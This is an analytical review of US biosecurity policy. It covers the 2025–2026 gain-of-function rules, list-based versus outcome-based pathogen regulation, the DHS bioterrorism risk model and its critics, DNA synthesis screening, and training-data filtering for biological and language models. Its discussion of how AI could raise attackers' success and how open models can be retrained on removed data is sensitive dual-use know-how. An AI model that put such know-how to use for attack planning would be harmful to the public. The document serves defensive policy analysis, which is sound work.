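Institutions had prepared to follow the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives an agent new or stronger properties, with too little oversight. It told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

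The order did not contain the replacement policy, but it immediately required agencies to pause or end funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects. On 18 June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, gave institutions until 30 June to check all their projects against the new definition and report any that met it, according to Elliott (2025). The government published the replacement policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after the order's deadline.

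That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaces the DURC policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the 2017 guidance. It describes itself as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Instead of listing agents, it defines a biological agent very broadly, to include any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm living things or natural resources, or damage food or equipment.

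The policy does list seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them already appeared in the Fink report of 2004. The policy prohibits funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". One example it gives is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Research that might meet this definition can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead.

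| Rule | Agents covered | Outcomes covered | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | 7 | Replaced |
| DURC policy of 2024, Category 1 | All select agents, all of Risk Group 4, part of Risk Group 3 and some agents identified by biosafety level | 9 | Replaced |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any agent that fits a broad definition of harm | 7, if they could have serious consequences for society | Issued, with review arrangements still to come |
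| Select agent regulations | 63 named agents and toxins | None required, since possession is enough | In force |

The new policy leaves the select agent regulations and export controls unchanged. As of early October 2026, whether a laboratory may keep an agent still depends on a list, but to know whether the government may fund an experiment, the laboratory has to predict its results. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the federal standard for screening DNA orders is also due to change on 13 October, from checking whether a sequence resembles those of listed agents to checking what it does.

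Much of the system for applying the policy does not exist yet. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July, agencies have until about 18 October to set up the independent review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions then have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November. The 2025 order's suspension of funding continues until the guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

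NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines that contain the risk groups and to put the classifications in supplementary material. If the proposal is adopted, any policy that cites the current guidelines for its risk groups would need a new reference. Comments are open until 19 October 2026.

The July policy also covers some work with AI. If a researcher designs an agent on a computer and then proposes to make it, the proposal generally comes under the policy's funding ban. For now, purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves one of the foreign countries, institutions or people that the government will name as being of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments that involve both biology and AI.

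### The argument over lists

The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A scientist and an inspector can look up the same entry to find out whether the rules apply to an organism. Certainty matters more as penalties rise. Under the July 2026 policy, researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies as dangerous gain-of-function research, and institutions must certify their applications under penalty of law. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But whether work qualifies depends on terms such as "substantial risk" and on what experts would expect to happen. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of press coverage from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague to clarify what the government will fund.

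The drafters tried to reduce this uncertainty by defining "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The independent body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work does not qualify. These measures may make decisions more consistent over time, but the first researchers to apply the definition will have few earlier decisions to guide them.

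Lists are also easier to enforce. The Federal Select Agent Program found in its annual report for 2024 that registered laboratories were generally compliant and that none of the few reported incidents had created a significant risk to public health or agriculture. This is the regulator's assessment of its own programme, and it covers only laboratories that chose to register, so it cannot show how well the list deters people who don't register.

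Critics reply that enforcing an outdated list precisely has limited value. One commenter on the 2024 rule argued that a list could no longer deal with unknown, accidental and engineered threats, and asked for a tiered programme based on risk. The CDC answered that Congress requires it to keep a list, and that it might consider more tiers at the next review. It did not answer the objection that a list cannot deal with these threats. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, similarly welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain research projects because he thinks no number of lists could cover everything that the life sciences might produce.

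The listing of the SARS hybrids shows that regulators can add a foreseeable threat almost at once, which partly answers the complaint about lag, but they still have to know what to add. An outcome-based rule can apply to an experiment that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, provided that the people doing the experiment recognise the danger.

The other complaint is that lists burden useful research. Scientists and livestock groups told the CDC that listing *Brucella* had discouraged people from entering the field and slowed work on diagnostic tests and wildlife vaccines. The CDC accepted much of this, although it expected the removal to save only about $8,800, because 109 of the 112 facilities registered for the bacteria also held other select agents and would stay in the programme. That estimate does not count the laboratories that never took up the work because of the rules, which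 was the scientists' main concern.

Dropping the list does not necessarily reduce the burden. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, most biologists could stop checking once they saw that they worked with none of the fifteen agents. The new policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to evaluate all their life-science research against its definitions. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Those consequences reflect the government's concerns better than an organism's name does, but they take more time and expertise to assess. A list therefore remains the more practical way to control who may hold an agent, even if it is a poor guide to which experiments deserve funding.

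## Attempts to measure the risk of listed agents

The lists described so far sort agents into groups, but an agent's group doesn't show how likely someone is to use it or how many people would die. In the first edition of its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in January 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to estimate both for 28 agents from the CDC's categories. The CDC's experts had left out the likelihood of use in 1999.

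A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS asked the National Research Council to review its method. The council's final report, published in September 2008, advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS rejected much of the criticism. The two sides argued over mathematical details, but they mainly disagreed about whether a probability can describe a decision that an attacker has not yet made.

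### How the assessment worked

DHS borrowed its method from nuclear safety, where engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor might fail. They draw an *event tree*, which starts from one event and branches at each step into what could happen next. Each route through the tree is a scenario. Multiplying the probabilities along the route gives the scenario's probability, and multiplying that by the expected number of deaths gives the scenario's share of the risk.

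Suppose that in a much simplified tree, a group has a 10% chance of choosing a certain agent, a 20% chance of preparing it successfully and a 50% chance of avoiding arrest. The scenario then has a probability of 1%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the scenario adds ten expected deaths per attempt.

DHS's event tree had 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The stages started with how often a group would attempt an attack, continued through its choice of target and agent and its preparations, and ended with the attack and its detection. The authorities could intervene at several points, so many paths through the tree ended without an attack. Separate models estimated the deaths from the paths that reached the end.

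The tree for a single agent could in theory have 350 million routes, which depended on more than 5,000 distinct probabilities, but the trees DHS solved had between 1,184 and 192,928 routes. Experts gave an average estimate of each probability and some indication of how uncertain they were. DHS's software then drew 500 sets of probabilities from these estimates and solved the tree once for each set. According to the National Research Council, most of the experts came from Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the system. DHS said that intelligence analysts had provided the judgements about terrorists' choices.

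The main result was a chart with one vertical bar for each agent. A dot marked the average expected deaths, and the ends of the bar marked the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS divided all the figures by the total risk from the 28 agents, so the averages added up to 1. The chart therefore showed each agent's share of the total, but not the total number of expected deaths.

### Attackers who respond to defences

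The National Research Council called it a fundamental problem that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms or equipment failures. Unlike storms or equipment, terrorists can respond to defenses. A terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled a vaccine against one agent may switch to another. The committee thought DHS should calculate the probability of an attacker's choice as a result of the analysis, rather than ask experts to supply it as an input.

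In a hypothetical case with two agents, an attack with X would kill 1,000 people and an attack with Y would kill 800. Experts think an attacker is equally likely to use either, so the expected toll is 900. The government then buys a medicine that cuts the deaths from X to 100. If the probabilities stay at 50% each, the expected toll falls by half, to 450. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would have used X before the purchase and would use Y after it, so the toll would fall only from 1,000 to 800. Assuming fixed probabilities would therefore greatly overstate the medicine's benefit.

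The committee noticed the same weakness in DHS's model. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less harmful than they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would change, but its estimate of the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes several alternatives. The simplest was to keep the tree but replace each chance event that stood for a terrorist's decision with a choice of the branch that would do the most expected damage. Another was a three-step calculation in which the government chooses its defences *d*, the attacker observes them and chooses an attack *a*, and the government responds with whatever mitigation *m* its earlier choices allow:

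min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − reduction(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

This calculation finds the defences that minimise the damage from the attacker's best option. The committee also suggested game theory and *red teaming*, in which people play the terrorists. It acknowledged that any one of these methods might not be enough alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game-theory approach would take to run on problems of realistic size.

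DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' goals and likely reasoning when estimating probabilities. It also thought the alternatives exaggerated what attackers know. A terrorist who always picks the most damaging option must be able to predict the results of each one, and DHS pointed out that the government's own models could not always do so after years of work. Attackers act on the damage they expect to cause, and modelling that would require information about their beliefs, which is even harder to get than information about their activities.

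DHS also commissioned two risk analysts to poll other specialists and review the literature. The analysts found that experts disagreed about whether event trees were suited to analyzing terrorism risk, and that some thought an analysis without them would have serious shortcomings. The poll suggests that the committee had presented a contested view as more settled than it was, but it isn't conclusive, because DHS commissioned it to answer its critics.

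DHS was right that real terrorists are not perfect planners, and the committee itself described its three-step model as very conservative because it protects against the worst attack available. But DHS's reply does not solve the original problem. The analysts' probabilities reflected the defences that existed when they gave them, however carefully they thought about terrorists' goals. This is a serious limitation in a model meant to guide purchases, because DHS would have to ask the analysts for new probabilities after every major purchase to avoid repeating the error in the example of X and Y.

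### Shares of an unknown total

The committee also objected to DHS dividing every result by the total. If the United States cut deaths from each of the 28 agents by two-thirds, every agent's share would stay the same. No one could use the shares to decide whether a defence was worth its cost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, similarly complained that the assessment did not indicate how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or natural disease.

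DHS answered that officials in the White House and within DHS had asked for relative risk, and that it could easily undo the division that made the results relative. This defence is reasonable if officials only want to know which of the 28 agents deserves attention first, but relative risk doesn't show whether any of them exceeds an acceptable level of risk.

The relative scale also made one mathematical mistake less important. The mistake was in DHS's estimate of how many attacks a group would carry out after a first success. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the series ends at the first failure, the expected total is 1/(1 − *p*), or 10 attacks when *p* is 0.9. DHS's published formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version from Battelle gave 91. DHS admitted the error but said it did not affect the published results, because it changed every agent's risk by the same factor,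 which cancelled out in the division.

The National Research Council and DHS also disagreed about whether experts should give ranges for their probabilities. If an expert thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected number of deaths is the same as if the expert had simply said 20%. The Council therefore recommended asking for single probabilities, which would make the assessment faster and easier to check. DHS wanted to keep the ranges because they showed officials how uncertain the results were. Without them, it said, officials would have wrongly accepted an exact ranking of agents from "1 to N" as sound.

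DHS and the committee disagreed about which model the committee had reviewed. The committee said that DHS's model of how disease spreads needed far more data than existed for any agent on the list. DHS replied that the committee had looked at a proposal for the 2008 edition of the assessment, and that the 2006 edition had used this kind of model for only the six contagious agents. DHS also complained that the committee's interim report had found the overall method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its mind after reading the full assessment. DHS said it had sent the full assessment to leading members of the committee months before the interim report came out.

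### What changed in later editions

DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks and extended the 2008 edition to cover indirect economic losses, environmental damage and effects on agriculture. It also adopted a better way of calculating relative risk, developed with a committee member, but the results still had no absolute scale. It planned to start exploring models of adaptive attackers in the 2009 budget year. In October 2008, DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future editions, which left it to decide which ones qualified. The most fundamental criticism was still unresolved when the second edition appeared.

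A January 2007 directive required DHS to produce a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of these threats since 2004. The assessments had directly informed only two of the 12 DHS response plans that GAO examined. The planners in those two cases thought the assessments were more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. The figures cover all four types of threat, and GAO did not test whether the rankings of biological agents were correct.

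### How far specialists disagree

DHS relied on experts because there have been too few biological attacks to calculate probabilities from past events. Estimating probabilities is difficult even for natural hazards with long records. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that 50 to 100 years of measurements on a river cannot provide a reliable estimate of a flood expected once in 1,000 years. Although the review adds that geological traces and records from nearby rivers can help, no comparable evidence exists for bioterrorism.

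If experts largely agreed, their judgement might partly make up for the missing data. Officials who regulate risky research need some idea of how likely biological weapons are to threaten the country, so Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed 59 US specialists from fields such as biology, public health, defence, counterterrorism and arms control. One question was how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years.

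The study used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the second round lets people reconsider. In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a presentation of the study, Boddie reports that the experts disagreed widely about the threat, including about who was most and least likely to carry out an attack.

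An average can hide this kind of division. If half a panel put the chance of an attack at 5% and the other half at 95%, the average would be 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. An event tree that used this figure would still produce a precise result.

The survey did not cover the thousands of narrower probabilities that DHS needed. Some of those may be easier to judge, especially where laboratories have studied the technical question. But the choice of agent depends on the attacker, and the panel could not agree on who that would be.

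Discussion does not always bring experts closer together either. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a later forecasting tournament in which specialists in biological risk exchanged arguments with *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events. The typical specialist put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.01%. The superforecasters had lowered their estimates during the tournament, while the specialists had slightly raised theirs. Only seven specialists completed the final survey, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome than the attacks DHS considered, so the hundredfold gap is only a rough indication of how far informed people can differ.

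### Comparing Tier 1 with the other select agents

Another approach is to find which measurable features are associated with the decisions regulators have already made. *Trimming tiers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, does this for the select agent list. It addresses a practical problem, since the government had published criteria for adding agents to Tier 1 but none for removing them. The only two changes to the tier since 2012 were additions. The study contrasts this with the US endangered species list, which uses the same criteria for adding and removing species.

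The researchers reviewed the literature on every select agent and compared the 15 in Tier 1 with the 48 outside it. They chose seven of the features they thought most likely to have influenced regulators, including untreated mortality, spread between hosts and the availability of vaccines and treatments. They also included the type of agent, the hosts it affects and whether anyone had tried to make it into a weapon.

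The researchers calculated an *odds ratio* for each feature that an agent either has or lacks. Treatments exist for 11 of the 15 Tier 1 agents (odds of 11 to 4) and 6 of the other 48 (odds of 6 to 42), so the odds ratio is 19.25. Tier 1 agents are about six times as likely to have a treatment (73% versus 12.5%). The study describes them as 19.25 times more likely, but that figure compares odds. The researchers counted a ratio of at least 3, or at most 0.33, as a clear difference, following a convention from clinical research.

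| Feature | Tier 1 agents | Other select agents | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine developed | 73.3% | 37.5% | 4.6 |
| Vaccine available | 40.0% | 14.6% | 3.9 |
| Treatment available | 73.3% | 12.5% | 19.3 |
| Past attempts to make a weapon | 80.0% | 52.1% | 3.7 |
| Spreads between hosts | 53.3% | 56.2% | 0.9 |

Average untreated mortality was also higher in Tier 1, at 48% compared with 24%, and a statistical test suggested that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison mixes different kinds of harm, because the researchers counted lost crop yield as "mortality" for plant diseases, but the difference remained when they considered only agents that infect people.

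The results for vaccines and treatments seem to be the opposite of what one would expect, since federal law counts an effective medicine as a reason to leave an agent off the list. The researchers attribute this to governments spending more on medicines for the agents they feared most. If they are right, anyone who used these data to build a formula for predicting how dangerous a new agent is would wrongly conclude that having a treatment makes an agent more dangerous.

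Some of the ratios are also fragile because the numbers are small. Twelve of the 15 Tier 1 agents had a history of attempts to make them into weapons. If one of those reports were false, the ratio would fall from 3.7 to about 2.5, below the study's threshold. The researchers warn that a group of 15 limits what statistics can show and that public information about weapons programmes is often anecdotal.

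*Trimming tiers* also proposes numerical goals for removing agents. Government experts already have data sheets that score each agent on a range of criteria. The researchers suggest setting targets on some of these scales, such as a score in the lower half or an improvement of two levels. An agent that met at least one target would become a candidate for leaving Tier 1, and one that met at least three would become a candidate for leaving the list altogether. Officials would still make the decision, and the researchers leave the number of targets required up to them.

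Such a rule would give laboratories and funders something to work towards, which the present system does not. However, its numbers come from judgements about what is attainable, and the researchers do not estimate how much risk would remain after an agent had met one target or three. Counting targets also gives a modest improvement on one scale the same weight as a large one on another. A score can also improve because scientists have measured a property more accurately, not because something like a new vaccine has reduced the risk. That may still be a good reason to relax the rules if the old score was too high.

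### What a number for each agent would have to include

A single risk figure for an agent combines how much harm it would do with how likely someone is to use it successfully. Clinical records and experiments can narrow the estimate of harm, at least for diseases that doctors have seen often. The likelihood of successful use depends on who the attackers are, what they know and what defences they face. Publishing the two estimates separately, with ranges, makes sense because readers can then replace a doubtful assumption without discarding the rest.

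Broad groups are also easier to defend than exact ranks. DHS ran a simpler analysis alongside its event tree, scoring agents on several criteria, and reported that this analysis confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The other 20% to 25% depended on the method. The agreement is encouraging, but DHS carried out both analyses, so they may share some mistakes.

AI further complicates these measurements because it could change attackers' abilities by different amounts for different agents. Suppose an attempt with agent P has a 1% chance of success and would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded, while an attempt with agent Q has a 20% chance and would kill 1,000. Q has the higher expected toll, at 200 deaths against 100. If help from a model raised the chances to 5% and 25%, P would have the higher expected toll, at 500 deaths against 250, although neither agent had changed. Expected-harm models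 for AI, such as the one in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, have to estimate this change in attackers' abilities explicitly.

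## From agent names to sequences, functions and training-data filters

Analysts who estimate the risk from an agent assume that everyone knows what the agent is. This is usually true in a laboratory, where a tube arrives with a label and the recipient copies the name into its records. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) describes this as a chain of custody and as the setting in which the select agent rules work best.

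A company that makes DNA to order has no such label, because the customer sends only a string of letters. The developer of a biological AI model is slightly better off, since public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. But the developer still has to decide which strains and relatives of a listed agent to remove from the training data.

### What a name leaves undecided

A species often includes both harmless and dangerous strains. The select agent list deals with some of these cases in footnotes, but a program cannot apply a footnote until someone turns it into a test of the sequence.

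The 2010 report divides the rest of the problem into *content* and *distance*. Content is how much of an agent's genome a sequence must contain to count as the agent rather than a fragment of it. For a toxin, one gene may be enough. Distance is how similar each part must be to the known version.

Screening by sequence similarity alone can flag the wrong organism. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous strain's version of a gene matches the reference sequence at 97% of positions, and a harmless relative's version matches at 98%. A cut-off of 95% flags both, and a cut-off of 98% flags only the harmless one. No cut-off for this gene flags only the dangerous strain, so the program has to compare other genes too.

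The National Research Council committee proposed a minimal list of parts for each select agent and a statistical profile for each part. Scientists would test the system on known genomes, including those of close relatives that are not on the list. The committee wanted each agent's name to cover modified versions that experts think would probably behave like the agent, but not existing organisms that the rules do not cover.

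A sequence that passed such a test would get the agent's name and therefore its legal status. The test would not show that the sequence could produce a working pathogen. The committee thought only an experiment could establish that, and that regulators didn't need to know it to set a clear boundary between regulated and unregulated sequences.

### Why the committee rejected prediction

In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, suggested that experts consider replacing the list with a system that predicts properties such as virulence from a sequence. The National Research Council's committee later concluded that such a system was not feasible and would not be in the foreseeable future.

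Part of the obstacle is legal. The National Research Council described "select agent" as a policy designation, not a scientific description. When regulators list an agent, they also consider economic damage, intelligence reports and the availability of medicines, none of which is encoded in its genome.

Biological function is also very hard to predict. The committee thought the function of a single protein was the easiest to predict, followed by a group of proteins that work together, a whole organism in controlled conditions, and finally two organisms interacting in their natural environment. Whether a microbe causes disease or spreads depends on this last kind of interaction, because the host matters as much as the microbe. The committee expected reliable predictions to be decades away, and possibly more than a century.

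The committee also warned that software that could tell from a genome whether an organism would be dangerous could help someone design a dangerous organism. It therefore opposed any research programme devoted solely to predicting the properties of select agents, and recommended waiting to see what general biology research achieved.

Some of the committee's reasoning is now out of date. In 2010 it believed that nobody could design a genome from scratch. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which researchers used genome language models to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Predicting how a virus will behave in people is much harder, and Bloomfield and colleagues still assume that genetic information alone is a poor guide to it. The committee therefore still has a strong argument that the law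 needs more certainty than a model can offer, although its timescale looks too long.

The committee outlined a "yellow flag" system for sequences that were worrying but did not amount to a select agent. Scientists would keep a central database of sequences, add experimental evidence about what each one does, and review the evidence to decide which to flag. A flag would have no legal effect, so reviewers could add or remove one much faster than regulators can amend the select agent list. The committee offered this system and the classification scheme for consideration but did not recommend either, because it had not studied their costs or their effects on research.

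### How suppliers screen DNA orders

DNA suppliers already had to make such judgements every day. A supplier's software generally compares each order with a large database of known sequences to find the closest match. If that match belongs to an agent of concern, a staff member reviews the result and the customer. The match alone does not settle the review, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus.

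HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set baseline standards for this screening. Under the later *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), federal agencies would require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. The requirement applies to buyers, so a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers can ignore it. OSTP expected other funders to adopt the same rule.

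Many of the largest suppliers screen orders voluntarily, according to an *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* published by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. The signatories still wanted US law to require screening. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source if screening failed to stop it.

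The 2024 framework defined a sequence of concern as one whose best match was to an agent on either of two existing lists, the select agent list and the Commerce Control List, which sets US export controls. The framework applied this test to both the DNA or RNA and the protein it would encode. It exempted sequences also found in an unregulated organism or toxin.

The exception is necessary because related organisms share many genes. Like its harmless relatives, a bacterium on the select agent list needs genes for copying its DNA and digesting sugar, and their versions of these genes may be almost identical. If suppliers flagged all such genes, their staff would spend most of their time on orders that had nothing to do with disease.

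This definition is agent-based, although it works on sequences, so any delay in updating the two lists carries over to screening.

### From listed agents to function

Under the framework, the definition was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Suppliers would still check for listed agents but would also have to consider what a sequence does. Research has found that AI-designed proteins make similarity-based screening less reliable, which strengthens the case for screening for function as well.

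The definition depends on *known* functions, so a supplier can consult existing experiments on a gene. It does not have to predict the gene's function, which the National Research Council had declared impossible. The definition resembles the yellow flag system, except that a flag now affects whether a funded researcher may use the supplier.

The government planned to extend the definition beyond known functions. An FAQ from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists the advances that would inform the wider definition, including evidence that particular sequences contribute to disease, better ways to recognise sequences with equivalent functions, and predictive models that can assess unfamiliar sequences. Evidence about known sequences already exists for well-studied genes. Assessing unfamiliar sequences would require the kind of prediction that the committee doubted, although these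 predictions would be for single genes or proteins, which the committee considered the easiest case.

Function can also be hard to define. A protein that helps a microbe attach to human cells may contribute to an infection, but harmless gut bacteria have to attach to cells too. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be and whether a gene counts if it is harmful only in combination with others. A list of names leaves these decisions to the regulators who wrote it.

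It is not clear whether the change will happen on time. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. In early September 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, still said that a new version was on its way. As the October date approached, suppliers therefore faced a broader definition of sequences of concern under the old framework and a new version that might define them differently.

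### What developers removed from biological models

Screening can stop an order, but it does not change what a model has learned. The developers of two well-known biological models tried to address this by removing some sequences from the training data. They chose which sequences to remove more by broad biological group than by the official lists.

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. Its developers released a small open version trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says they removed data related to viruses and "some proteins belonging to organisms on the USDA Select Agents and Toxins list". They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes a protein's function in words.

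The first of these rules removes a whole branch of biology, including its harmless members. The second is agent-based, but the model card does not explain how the developers chose "some" proteins. It is also unclear which list they used, since the USDA has its own list of animal and plant agents and shares a combined one with the CDC. The third looks for keywords in descriptions, so it depends on the words biologists used when they labelled each protein.

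Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the paired letters of the DNA code) from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This filter depends on what a virus infects, so nobody has to update it when regulators amend an agent list.

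Both exclusions made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness of viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's basic ability to model the sequences of human viruses, and concludes that what a dataset contains shapes what a model can do.

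These results show that the models lost ability in the excluded area, as the developers intended, but not how much harder it became to cause harm, because a test of predictions about viruses also measures skills that vaccine designers need. A rule that covers all viruses of eukaryotes is easy to apply because it doesn't require distinguishing dangerous viruses from others, but it removes data on plant diseases and on the viruses that cause common colds along with data on the most dangerous pathogens.

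Excluding data from training is also less secure when a developer publishes the model. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* warns that others can train an open model further on the missing data, which may undo the precaution. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more control over further training.

*Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses and uses the CDC's list of bioterrorism agents to assess the model's training data, without removing anything. It considers the model a low biosecurity risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans, and only four of those are on the list. It also notes that the model was not trained on information about which hosts the viruses infect.

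The small share of human viruses in the training data is relevant, but the number of listed agents is not very informative, because the CDC's categories do not indicate how much a model could learn from an agent's proteins. The developers thought the rarity of human viruses probably limited their influence on the model. To test this, they could have trained a second version without those viruses and compared the two.

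### Filtering text for language models

Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model's training data is harder, because documents seldom have a label as clear as the name of a source organism. Many papers that name an agent are harmless, and a general article on laboratory methods may name none. Developers can use examples labelled by experts to train a second program, called a *classifier*, to judge which documents are hazardous.

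Even an accurate classifier removes a lot of harmless text when hazardous text is rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are hazardous. A classifier that recognises 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others removes 900 hazardous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95% of the documents it removes are harmless.

The mistakes that make up a 2% loss will not be spread evenly across subjects, because a classifier is more likely to remove a harmless document on virology than one on cookery. If the collection had 40,000 harmless documents on infectious disease and all the mistakes fell among them, the model would lose about half of that literature, but its average score on a broad test of general knowledge might hardly change. To find out how much useful knowledge a filter removes, a developer therefore has to test the model on harmless questions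 in the fields closest to the hazardous ones, such as clinical microbiology and vaccine research.

The most informative experiment is to train two models in the same way, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, and compare them on both hazardous and harmless questions. This is expensive because developers cannot tell from a finished model what it would have been like without certain documents, so they have to train a second one.

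*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering the training data of *open-weight* language models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. According to its title, filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into such models. A model trained to refuse a question may still have the knowledge to answer it, and filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the answer in the first place. This matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot supervise them after release.

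The same study's materials include instructions for a language model to rewrite dense scientific documents as multiple-choice exams and as lectures that keep all the technical terms and numbers. Because the same knowledge can appear in a journal article, a lecture or an exam question, any text filter has to recognise the content rather than rely on the document's style.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also published a filtering experiment in 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with other attempts to control what a model learns during training, separate from efforts to protect its parameters against theft or teach it to refuse harmful requests. They point out that few proposals would control the data before any developer can obtain it.

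A model trained on filtered data may still be able to read about the removed subject if a user supplies a document or the model can search the web. Filtering is therefore most effective when a model is used without outside sources, and other safeguards have to cover what it can look up.

### Grading data by what it could teach a model

Each of these developers chose its own exclusions. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a common system of five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs), which classify pathogen data by what a model could learn from the data. They describe it in a February 2026 article in *Science* and in more detail in the paper already mentioned. The name is modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

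| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | Hardware keys and watermarked data |
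| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for viral families likely to infect people | Approval of each use | Analysis inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Traits enhanced beyond those of known natural strains, for viral families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | As for BDL-3, with further identity checks |

The level depends on both the group of viruses and the type of information. A genome sequence alone from a human virus would normally be at BDL-1, but measurements of how the virus's mutations affect transmission could be at BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues treat such measurements as more sensitive because a model may not work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. All the restricted levels concern viruses, which reflects the paper's focus on pandemics.

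For the two highest levels, the proposal recommends *trusted research environments*. Researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use this arrangement for patient records, including in England's OpenSAFELY system. Under the proposal, a model trained on the most hazardous data might also have to stay inside the environment.

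The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board, set up by Congress, would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. Researchers could appeal to a neutral body. Unlike the US policies on dual-use research, the rules would apply to private companies as well as to universities with federal grants.

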